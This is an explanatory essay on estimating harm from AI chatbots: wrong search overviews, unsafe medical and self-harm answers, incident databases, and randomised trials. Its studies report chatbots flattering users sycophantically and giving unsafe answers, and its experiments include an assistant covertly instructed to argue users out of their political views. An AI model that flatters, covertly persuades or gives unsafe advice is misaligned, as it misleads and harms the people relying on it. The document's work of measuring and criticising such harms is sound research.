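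If all 5 trillion searches a year produced an overview and 9% of those overviews were wrong, there would be 450 billion wrong answers a year. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumes that half of searches produce one, which gives 225 billion.

Researchers have measured lower shares. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found overviews on about 18% of the Google searches that a panel of American adults made in March 2025. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found them for 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries run in March and April 2026.

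| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong answers a year, at 9% | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 450 billion | 51 million |
| 50% (Chandler) | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 18% (Chapekis and colleagues) | 81 billion | 9 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues) | 62 billion | 7 million |

Neither measured share represents all Google searches today. The 18% is from early 2025, and more than half of the trending queries were about sports, a topic that seldom produces an overview. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 64.7% of queries phrased as questions. The figure of "tens of millions an hour" would be correct only if about 40% or more of searches produced overviews, which is possible but unproven.

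The 9% error rate is a bigger problem because Oumi's searches were unlike many everyday ones, such as looking up a shop's opening hours. They came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) and designed to be hard for the best models of the time. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that at least one AI model had failed each question during screening. One question is when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Oumi also repeated a search several times if no overview appeared, so its 91% is the accuracy of the overviews Google does show for hard trivia.

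Google made this objection too. Its spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google", and he was right. He also complained that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Google's corrected version, has only 1,000 questions, though it dropped most of the others for reasons such as duplication. Resolving conflicts between sources removed 145 questions and raised one Google model's score from 54.0% to 56.5%. A shift of that size would reduce the overviews' error rate from 9% to 6.5%, so wrong answers in SimpleQA would account for part of the error rate but not most of it. The study also undercounts errors, because Oumi marked only the answer to the question and ignored any false statements in the rest of the overview.

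Even an accurate count of wrong answers would not measure harm, because some errors don't matter. A reader who thinks the Marley museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986 is not harmed. In the four-factor formula, the 450 billion figure covers only exposure and prevalence. Readers seem unlikely to catch the errors that do matter, since Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked on a source cited in an overview in only about 1% of visits. Those who clicked might not have learned much, because 56% of the correct answers in February linked to pages that did not fully support them.

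The Decoder points out that the study also didn't measure how often people get wrong answers from ordinary search results. If people who relied on those results got 12% of the same questions wrong, the overviews would be preventing errors overall. The evidence on whether overviews cite more credible sources is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews were more credible on average than the other results on the page. For health questions, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found that the cited pages did worse than Google's top five results on four of six credibility criteria. Neither team tested what readers believed afterward, which would require an experiment.

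### Unsafe answers to medical questions

Wrong medical advice is more likely to hurt someone than a wrong date. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues asked four chatbots 222 questions, nearly all in late 2024. The questions, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever, came from search engine suggestions. Doctors judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

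The share of answers they rated as problematic ranged from 22% for Claude to 43% for Llama. They considered 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's unsafe, meaning that some part of the answer could harm a patient who acted on it. For example, several answers suggested giving water to babies, which can kill a young infant.

Draelos and colleagues then multiply the 5% by 43 million medical questions a month to get more than 2 million unsafe answers. But their introduction gives 43 million as the number of people in the United States who ask a chatbot a medical question at least once a month. If each of them asked three questions a month, there would be about 6.5 million unsafe answers.

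Even with this mistake fixed, the estimate would be unreliable, because the 5% applies only to the questions in the test. The team tested only requests for advice, which are more dangerous than requests for information. It also included no details about the patient. A real parent might mention that the baby is four weeks old, which would help, or might describe the symptoms misleadingly. Duke Today's *The Hidden Risks of Asking AI for Health Advice* (2026) describes a collection of 11,000 real health conversations, in which people ask emotional, leading or risky questions unlike exam-style test prompts. The companies have also replaced all four models since 2024.

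An answer rated "unsafe" did not necessarily harm anyone. Advice to give water for constipation is dangerous for a two-month-old baby but not for a six-year-old, and some parents will call a doctor before following it. Only one doctor rated each answer, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed.

Other sets of questions give very different rates. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports on a study that asked five chatbots about subjects where misinformation is common, such as vaccines, stem cells and nutrition. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google and got an overview for 96.4% of them. For some questions, doctors had listed in advance a specific false or harmful claim that a bad answer might make. The language model used for grading flagged that claim in 22.2% of the overviews for those questions.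 A critic of AI could accurately quote 5%, 22% or 50%, depending on the questions and the definition of a bad answer.

### Forecasting what a small test misses

Like a small sample of people who followed the medicine advice, a small set of test questions will usually miss a rare problem completely.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from the same questions. Instead of checking one answer to each, they estimate the probability p that the question produces the bad behaviour, for example by asking it many times. Most questions have a tiny p and a few have a much larger one. The largest p rises in a regular way with the number of questions, n:

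−log(largest p among n questions) ≈ A × n^(−k)

The constants A and k come from the ten riskiest questions in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a p of 0.1% and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 1%. The left side then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6 in natural logarithms. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a p of about 4.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%.

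Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Their forecasts of the worst question were more often too high than too low, which is the safer mistake. But a forecast based on ten questions depends heavily on which ten are in the test, and the method assumes the public will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers.

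The method suits the medicine case better than the kettle case. A few unusually risky questions might cause most of the injuries from careless medical advice, so it helps to know how bad the worst one will be. The kettle losses come from millions of ordinary questions, and their total depends on the average answer.

OpenAI gets more realistic questions by reusing old conversations. It removes the previous model's answer from a real ChatGPT conversation, has a new model write a replacement, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. It tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they could see any data from its release, so they couldn't adjust the forecasts to fit.

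The company's paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compares the forecasts with two simpler ones, one based on the previous model's rates and the other on deliberately difficult prompts. When a behaviour's rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay forecast was closer to the true rate in 12 of 15 comparisons, which is a good result but comes from a small number of cases.

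gmagazine reports that the replay cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion prompts a day, a problem just below that limit would still occur about 12,500 times a day. OpenAI also replays only the conversations of users who let it use their data to improve its models, and people who refuse may well discuss more sensitive things. The users never saw the new answers, so nobody can tell what they would have done with them.

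An outsider could run the same test with public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines this option for OpenAI, using WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the chats. Someone with a question about a divorce or an embarrassing rash would probably not accept those terms, so WildChat probably has too few of these chats.

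### Chats from people who volunteer

Paying people to share their normal chats avoids some of these problems. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that sends each ChatGPT or Claude answer to a second language model, usually from a different company. That model checks for 14 kinds of problem, such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. Forty-five people used the extension for two weeks, and it showed them its warnings only in the second week.

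About 44% of the 6,674 answers checked were flagged. About two-thirds of conversations contained at least one flagged answer. More than nine in ten flagged answers had only low-severity problems, most often a possible invented fact.

These figures do not mean that two-thirds of conversations harm people. One of the 14 categories is relying on the chatbot for medical or legal judgement, so even an excellent answer about a sprained ankle could trigger a warning. The second model also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 100 conversations, it agreed with the researchers 75% of the time about whether there was any problem. If all its mistakes were false alarms, and it made them at the same rate in the field, only about a third of conversations would contain a real problem. About 14% of the conversations concerned products or services to buy, but none of the categories covers recommending an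 overpriced product.

The participants were also unusual. Elangovan and colleagues recruited them through a website for paid research and accepted only people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. Of the 419 people who started the eligibility survey, 134 qualified and 45 completed the study. Those 45 were willing to install software that recorded their chats, and they may have kept their most private questions out of the recordings.

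In another study, Jared Moore of Stanford and colleagues analysed the chats of 19 people selected because they had reported psychological harm from chatbots (Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*). The chats contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. The researchers classified more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, a category that includes telling users that they are geniuses.

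Everyone in this group reported harm, so the study cannot show how common such harm is. The 70% also does not show that flattery caused the harm, since chatbots might flatter other heavy users just as often. Comparing the 19 with similar users who were not harmed would help settle that. The chats are still valuable because they show how a conversation develops over thousands of messages, which no set of test questions can do.

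### What a random panel would add

Suppose a tenth of users are heavy users, who get a bad answer in 30% of their conversations, while the rate for everyone else is 10%. The average rate across all users is 12%. If heavy users make up 60% of a group of volunteers, the group's average is 22%. Researchers who know how common heavy users are can correct for this by giving them less weight, but not for differences they don't know about, such as a habit of asking about illegal drugs.

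In a random panel, the researchers choose whom to invite, so fewer of these differences arise. Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center used a panel of 900 American adults whom the polling firm Ipsos had recruited through a sample of home addresses. Participants installed software that recorded which web pages they visited during one month. Some people will always refuse such software, so this kind of panel reduces selection bias but doesn't remove it.

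The same approach would be harder with chatbots. Pew needed only the addresses of the search pages, and it ran the searches again in April to see which produced an overview. A private chat has no public address, so the software would have to read the conversation. It could do so on the participant's computer and send the researchers only labels, such as "recommended a kettle, cheaper equivalent available". This would protect privacy, but nobody could check the labels against the text.

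A browsing panel could also show what people do after a chat, which a company's logs normally cannot. Pew recorded whether each person clicked on a result, searched again or stopped browsing. A similar panel could record whether someone who asked an assistant about kettles then bought the one it recommended, though not which one they would have bought otherwise.

Panels work best for common problems. If 5% of users received a slanted recommendation in a given month, a panel of 900 users would include about 45 of them. But OpenAI found explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users. At that rate, the same panel would include only one or two such people in a typical week.

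## Incident reports and estimates from public figures

A problem too rare to show up in a panel of 900 people may still reach the news if it ends in a death or a lawsuit. Incident databases collect such stories. Volunteers submit cases to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news articles. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents in 2026 and the OECD monitor held 9,218.

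### What the databases record

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues classified 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection. They found 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft and 95 of political manipulation, but only one of over-reliance on AI and one of addiction. Most incidents harmed someone other than the user, such as the subject of a deepfake. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up gradually seldom appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the same reason for having few cases of emotional dependence and subtle persuasion.

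A case has to pass six steps to enter a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and tell someone who reports it. The people who run the database must then find the report and decide that it fits their definition of an incident. If half of the cases that reached each step passed it, only 1.6% would enter the database. The kettle losses fail at the first step because the buyers don't notice them.

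The number of entries also depends on where editors look. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a large group from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he noticed reports of fake election videos there, then searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that relying on the media over-represents large, English-speaking companies.

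One entry in an incident database can cover a single victim or millions of bad answers. For example, the OECD monitor counts the entry *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* as one incident.

The trend in the number of entries is no easier to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, a rise of 55%. Three things determine this count:

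recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × chance that a case enters the database

Incident databases could show almost the same growth whether AI became much safer or more dangerous to use. If AI use doubled, harm per use fell by 40% and the chance of recording a case rose by 30%, the number of recorded cases would rise by 56%. If use doubled, harm per use rose by 50% and the chance of recording a case fell by 50%, the number would rise by 50%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives reasons why the chance of recording could rise or fall. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. The paper describes the second effect as probably much stronger.

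### How drug safety copes without a denominator

For decades, medicine regulators have collected reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, but these reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. The FDA, the US regulator, tells users of its database that they cannot use the reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. A report also doesn't prove that the drug caused the problem. Publicity and lawsuits change how many people report, as *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* explains.

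Drug safety researchers therefore compare reports with other reports. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe a common measure, the *proportional reporting ratio*:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to a particular side effect, and b is the number of other reports about that drug. The same two counts for all other drugs are c and d. A common rule flags a drug and side effect if the ratio is at least 2, at least three reports link them and the result passes a statistical test. Experts then read the individual reports to judge whether the drug is a plausible cause.

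The same calculation could apply to chatbots. Suppose a database has 1,000 reports about one assistant, 30 of which concern delusions, and 4,000 reports about other assistants, 40 of which do. Delusions make up 3% of the first group and 1% of the second, so the ratio is 3. This would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't show that the first assistant is three times as dangerous. If the company had prevented a billing fault that caused 500 of the first assistant's other reports, the ratio would have been 6 without any change in delusions. Cutroneo and colleagues stress that these measures cannot estimate risk, and complain that many published studies use them as if they could.

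To estimate risk, researchers need records of people who took a drug and came to no harm. The FDA gets these from health plans through its Sentinel system. According to a Sentinel Initiative presentation, 128.7 million people are currently adding data, and the system has billions of prescriptions and medical visits on file. Researchers can see who received a drug and who later fell ill. An equivalent for AI would have to link people's conversations to their medical or shopping records, which would intrude much more on their privacy.

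### Separating harm from exposure

Isaak Mengesha and colleagues wrote *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* to get more out of public data without such records. Their method starts with a question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For the kettles, the question might be "Among American adults who ask an assistant which kettle to buy, how many overpay because of the answer each year?" This prevents an analyst from counting injured people in one year and bad answers in the next.

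The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence. The top tier is a direct count from an authoritative source. The second is a combination of partial sources, such as a survey and a company's usage figures, and the third is a plausible range from experts. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. Incident databases normally supply only a minimum.

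Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and the two trends together place the problem in one of four categories:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

The name "mitigating" can be misleading, because total harm still grows if exposure rises faster than the rate falls. If the data cannot show the direction of either trend, the problem is "unclassifiable".

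The method works well for self-driving cars because American law requires companies to report crashes. Recorded crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. By contrast, Mengesha and colleagues found too little evidence to classify AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms or wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition.

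### An estimate of bad answers about self-harm

Their main example is how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when Americans seek support. The databases were little help. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but removing duplicates and general articles left only three cases, in which four people were harmed.

They built their main estimate from company figures instead. They used ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the proportion of its users in the United States to calculate that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's finding that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

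Finally, they assumed that chatbots handled 60% of these conversations badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Exposure tripled between the two years, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%, and the problem counts as mitigating. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in harm and 1.5 in exposure, the mitigating category received a weight of 59%, compared with 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating.

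The failure rates are the weakest part of the estimate. Mengesha and colleagues derived them from OpenAI's results on "challenging self harm and suicide conversations". OpenAI selected those conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so it warns against applying the error rates to ordinary use. The August version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 77% of them and the October version in 91%, close to the 80% and 92% in the estimate. Applying these rates to ordinary conversations makes both totals too high. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the estimate assumes, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000.

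Nobody outside the companies knows the right correction, because failure rates depend heavily on the test. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran several models on the same published tests in *Beyond Simulations*. GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers to 44% of the suicide and self-harm prompts in one test and to almost none in another.

They also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the team work. Clinicians read a random 600 and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At that rate, all 20,000 would include about 200 such conversations. The audit found three in which Ash failed to offer crisis resources, a failure rate of about 1.5% if that estimate is right. This is far below 60%, but Ash was built for these conversations, and offering a helpline doesn't guarantee that the rest of an answer was safe.

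The trend could still be right even if the totals are far too high, because the exaggeration cancels out if the hard test overstates failures by the same factor in both years. The assumed fall from 20% to 8% is a 60% reduction, close to the 65% that OpenAI estimated for real conversations. The earlier failure rate of 60% has less support. OpenAI's text gives only a relative figure for the improvement over GPT-4o, the previous default model. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5, whereas the estimate assumes an 87% reduction, from 60% to 8%. The clinicians may have rated different conversations, so this doesn't prove the 60% failure rate wrong, but the true improvement could be much smaller.

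Annual totals also don't show changes within 2025. The team's assumptions imply that Americans had about 31,000 bad conversations in a week of January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 in a week of December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The total for 2025 was higher than for 2024 because use grew quickly while the assumed failure rate stayed at 60% until July. A regulator who saw only the annual figures might conclude that the problem was still growing at the end of 2025.

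Using one company's rates for the whole industry could make the estimate too high or too low. ChatGPT's share of chatbot use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the assumption matters more in 2025. Character.AI, which had 45 million monthly users worldwide that year, could well have a higher failure rate than ChatGPT because it is popular with teenagers and its characters tend to agree with users.

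At least one error lowers the totals, because OpenAI's 0.15% covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the question also includes people who seek help with self-harm or less specific suicidal thoughts. I think the hard test probably causes a larger error in the other direction, so 4 million is more likely too high than too low. Even an accurate count wouldn't show how many people the answers affected.

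### What surveys and official statistics can add

Surveys can reach people who never complain. In 2025, the FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud, with losses of $8.65 billion. About 4,400 complaints, with losses of $632 million, mentioned AI. Mengesha and colleagues cite research for the FTC, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. If that share still applied, the 4,400 complaints would represent about 92,000 victims.

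Multiplying the $632 million by the same factor would probably give too high a total, because people who lose their savings have more reason to complain than people who lose $50. The 4.8% would also be far too high for the kettles, because kettle buyers, unlike fraud victims, usually don't discover their loss.

Surveys are more useful for estimating exposure. A December 2025 survey found that 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information, twice the share a year earlier. An October 2025 survey found that 35% of adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. Surveys that test public knowledge could also compare people who use assistants with people who don't. But the two groups differ in age, education and many other ways, and those differences might explain any gap between their scores.

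National statistics cover almost everyone, but small effects are hard to detect in them. Suppose a country typically has 50,000 suicides a year, and the number normally varies by about 1,000 in either direction. If chatbots contributed to 200 deaths, the total would rise by 0.4%, well within the usual variation. If they also prevented 150, the total would rise by only 50, and neither effect would be detectable. An increase of several thousand would be noticeable, but a recession or a change in how doctors record deaths could also cause one.

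Comparing regions can remove some of this variation. If chatbot use rose much faster in some regions than in others, researchers could check whether suicides also rose faster there. They would still have to rule out other differences between the regions, and there are few places to compare because chatbots spread almost everywhere within a few years.

The kettle losses might not appear in official price statistics, because a consumer price index follows the prices of particular products over time. The buyers spend $40 million more in total, but neither kettle's price has changed.

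## Experiments that measure the effect on people

Official statistics record what people did, but not what the same people would have done without an assistant. No single shopper can supply the answer either, because someone who saw the slanted recommendation cannot also be someone who didn't. A randomised experiment gets round this by comparing groups. With enough people, those who receive slanted answers and those who receive neutral ones have much the same mix of incomes and tastes, so the answers must explain any large difference in what they spend:

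effect per person = average outcome in the exposed group − average outcome in the unexposed group

If the exposed group spends $32 on a kettle and the other group spends $30, the slant costs $2 per person.

Comparisons without random assignment can mislead. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use of chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. That explanation may be right, but people whose friendships are already fading also have a reason to turn to a chatbot, and a survey cannot fully separate the two explanations.

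### Compared with what?

"Unexposed" can mean several things. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), Tappin argues that a chatbot has an effect only relative to some alternative, and that a different alternative can turn a harm into a benefit. Similarly, in medicine, a drug can work better than a placebo but worse than the existing treatment.

One of Tappin's examples is an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and the other two activities didn't reduce it. So the chatbot helped compared with YouTube but made little difference compared with a stranger. It might have looked harmful compared with an evening with friends, but the experiment didn't include one.

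Counting ChatGPT's wrong answers also can't show whether using it leaves people better or worse informed. In two experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but did about as well as people who searched the internet.

To learn how chatbots affect society, Tappin would compare their use with what people would otherwise have done. A company deciding whether to fix a flaw should instead compare the assistant with a version without the flaw, as in the kettle case.

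Finding out what people would otherwise have done is difficult. Browsing records show which websites people stop visiting, but they don't record calls to friends. Widespread use of chatbots can also change the alternative, since the friend someone would have called may be busy talking to one. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation raises the same problem because it covers decisions that people "would not have otherwise taken", and Tappin could not find any official guidance on what "otherwise" means.

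### Flattering advice

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested its effects in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

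On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75). In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel, and the effect on their willingness to make amends was two to three times as large. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those given disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given flattering ones.

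Tappin accepts that the experiments measure the difference between more and less flattering AI, but doubts that this difference is the harm of using a flattering assistant. In one experiment, the less flattering chatbot had instructions to regard the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without a flattering assistant, few people would have confided in anyone so hostile. They would more likely have talked to a spouse or friend, who might have flattered them just as much. Cheng and colleagues also found that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the humans were mostly advice columnists and strangers on Reddit.

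This criticism is largely right. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often read neutral answers as approval. The half-point effect is the difference between people who received opposite kinds of advice, so an estimate of the harm from ordinary flattery should probably use a smaller number. The experiment also measured what people said they intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

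*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder comparison over a longer period. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the flattering group and 5.70 in the neutral group.

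This gap was 0.20 *standard deviations*, a measure of how much people normally differ from one another. Most researchers would call a gap of that size small. The team found no significant difference in how much time people spent with others.

The 0.20 is again a comparison between two chatbots. The people with no chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, and the main results for satisfaction don't include them. The researchers also chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, because flattery could do the most damage there. A typical user asks about many other things.

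### Loneliness, with and without a comparison group

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Four members of the team worked at OpenAI. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but socialised less with other people. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused either change. The team suggests holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

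A trial of a well-being app called Flourish shows why a comparison group matters. According to *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell over a semester both among people who had the app and among people who didn't, but it fell faster among those with the app. Only that extra fall counts as a benefit. If the researchers had followed only people with the app, they might have credited it with the whole decline.

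Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics. People whose daily topics were personal ended up about 0.03 points lonelier on a 1-to-4 scale (roughly 0.04 standard deviations) than people who chose their own topics. But the analysis adjusted for time spent chatting, which the assigned topic and voice affected. Such an adjustment can partly undo the benefit of random assignment.

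People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were also lonelier at the end of the study. But they chose how long to use it, so, as with the Character.AI survey, loneliness may have caused the longer use.

Other trials have found short-term benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week were significantly less lonely than a comparison group on four of the seven days. The analysis included only people who completed all seven days, which could exaggerate the benefit if those who disliked the chatbot dropped out.

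The benefit may not last. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 talked to it only once. They varied how strongly the model's replies encouraged a relationship. Versions that encouraged one more strongly raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points out of 100. Four weeks of use brought no discernible improvement in psychological or social health. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a chat can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how someone feels a month later.

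### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Most experiments on persuasion pay people to discuss a particular political topic with a chatbot that openly argues for one side. AI is very effective in such conversations. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots told to argue for or against conspiracy theories substantially raised or lowered belief in them in conversations with 3,996 Americans.

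In these experiments, a persuasive conversation always takes place, but a company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to wait for the subject to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much difference this makes. They built their own assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and randomly divided 3,160 American voters into three groups.

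For one group, the assistant argued against the user's view on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end of the eight weeks, each person in one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
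|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The hidden persuasion had little effect partly because people rarely encountered it. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Mentions were this rare even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among people who encountered an argument because of the experiment, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a sentence or two in passing is much less persuasive than a whole conversation.

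An analyst who applied the 21 points to everyone who uses an assistant would therefore greatly overstate the harm. The 1 point already accounts for people who never encountered an argument, but it still isn't a forecast for an election. Participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, and Velez and colleagues chose a topic on which few people have firm views. Both probably increased the effect. On the other hand, a company could produce a larger effect by giving its assistant more forceful instructions or training it to persuade.

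The unexposed people in this trial still used an assistant, so the trial measures the harm from secret instructions. It cannot show whether using assistants in general changes political views.

Tadepalli (2026) concludes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in experiments have not carried over to the real world. The Velez trial supports the idea that they shrink a great deal. But a lack of visible cases is weak evidence that the effect is zero, since a 1-point shift would be hard to notice without a comparison group.

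### Why tiny effects need huge trials

The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect, measured in standard deviations (d). For an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% significance test, each group needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

| True effect (d) | People needed in each group | A similar result |
|---|---|---|
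| 0.36 | 120 | One open political conversation |
| 0.20 | 390 | Flattery and social satisfaction |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | |

A very small average effect can still harm many people. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and 5% of a billion users are severely lonely. If an assistant makes everyone lonelier by 0.01 standard deviations, about another million people become severely lonely. A trial with 500 people in each group would have only about a 5% chance of a statistically significant result, barely higher than if the assistant had no effect.

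Researchers need fewer participants if they measure people beforehand. Velez and colleagues had six earlier measures of each person's view on basic income, which let them remove much of the variation between people. Judging by their margin of error, this improved precision about as much as having five times as many participants. With equally good measures, detecting an effect of 0.01 would still take about 32,000 people in each group, far more than any of the trials above had. Measuring beforehand also wouldn't help much with kettles, because last year's purchases don't predict well which kettle someone will buy today.

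Most trials aim for larger effects. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied people who took relationship advice from a chatbot for five days, and planned for 380 people in each group in order to detect an effect of 0.30. This is sensible for testing whether personalised advice has a noticeable effect, but if such a trial finds nothing, there could easily still be an effect of 0.05.

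"No detected effect" therefore means only that the data could not rule out zero. For example, the confidence interval for the 1-point shift from hidden persuasion includes zero, but it also includes 3.7 points, or 370,000 votes in an electorate of 10 million. A regulator should consider the largest harm in the interval as well as the best estimate.

Small trials can also make an effect look larger than it is. If the true effect is 0.05 and each group has 340 people, a result has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. The average of only the significant results from such trials will therefore be at least three times the true effect.

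### An average can hide serious harm

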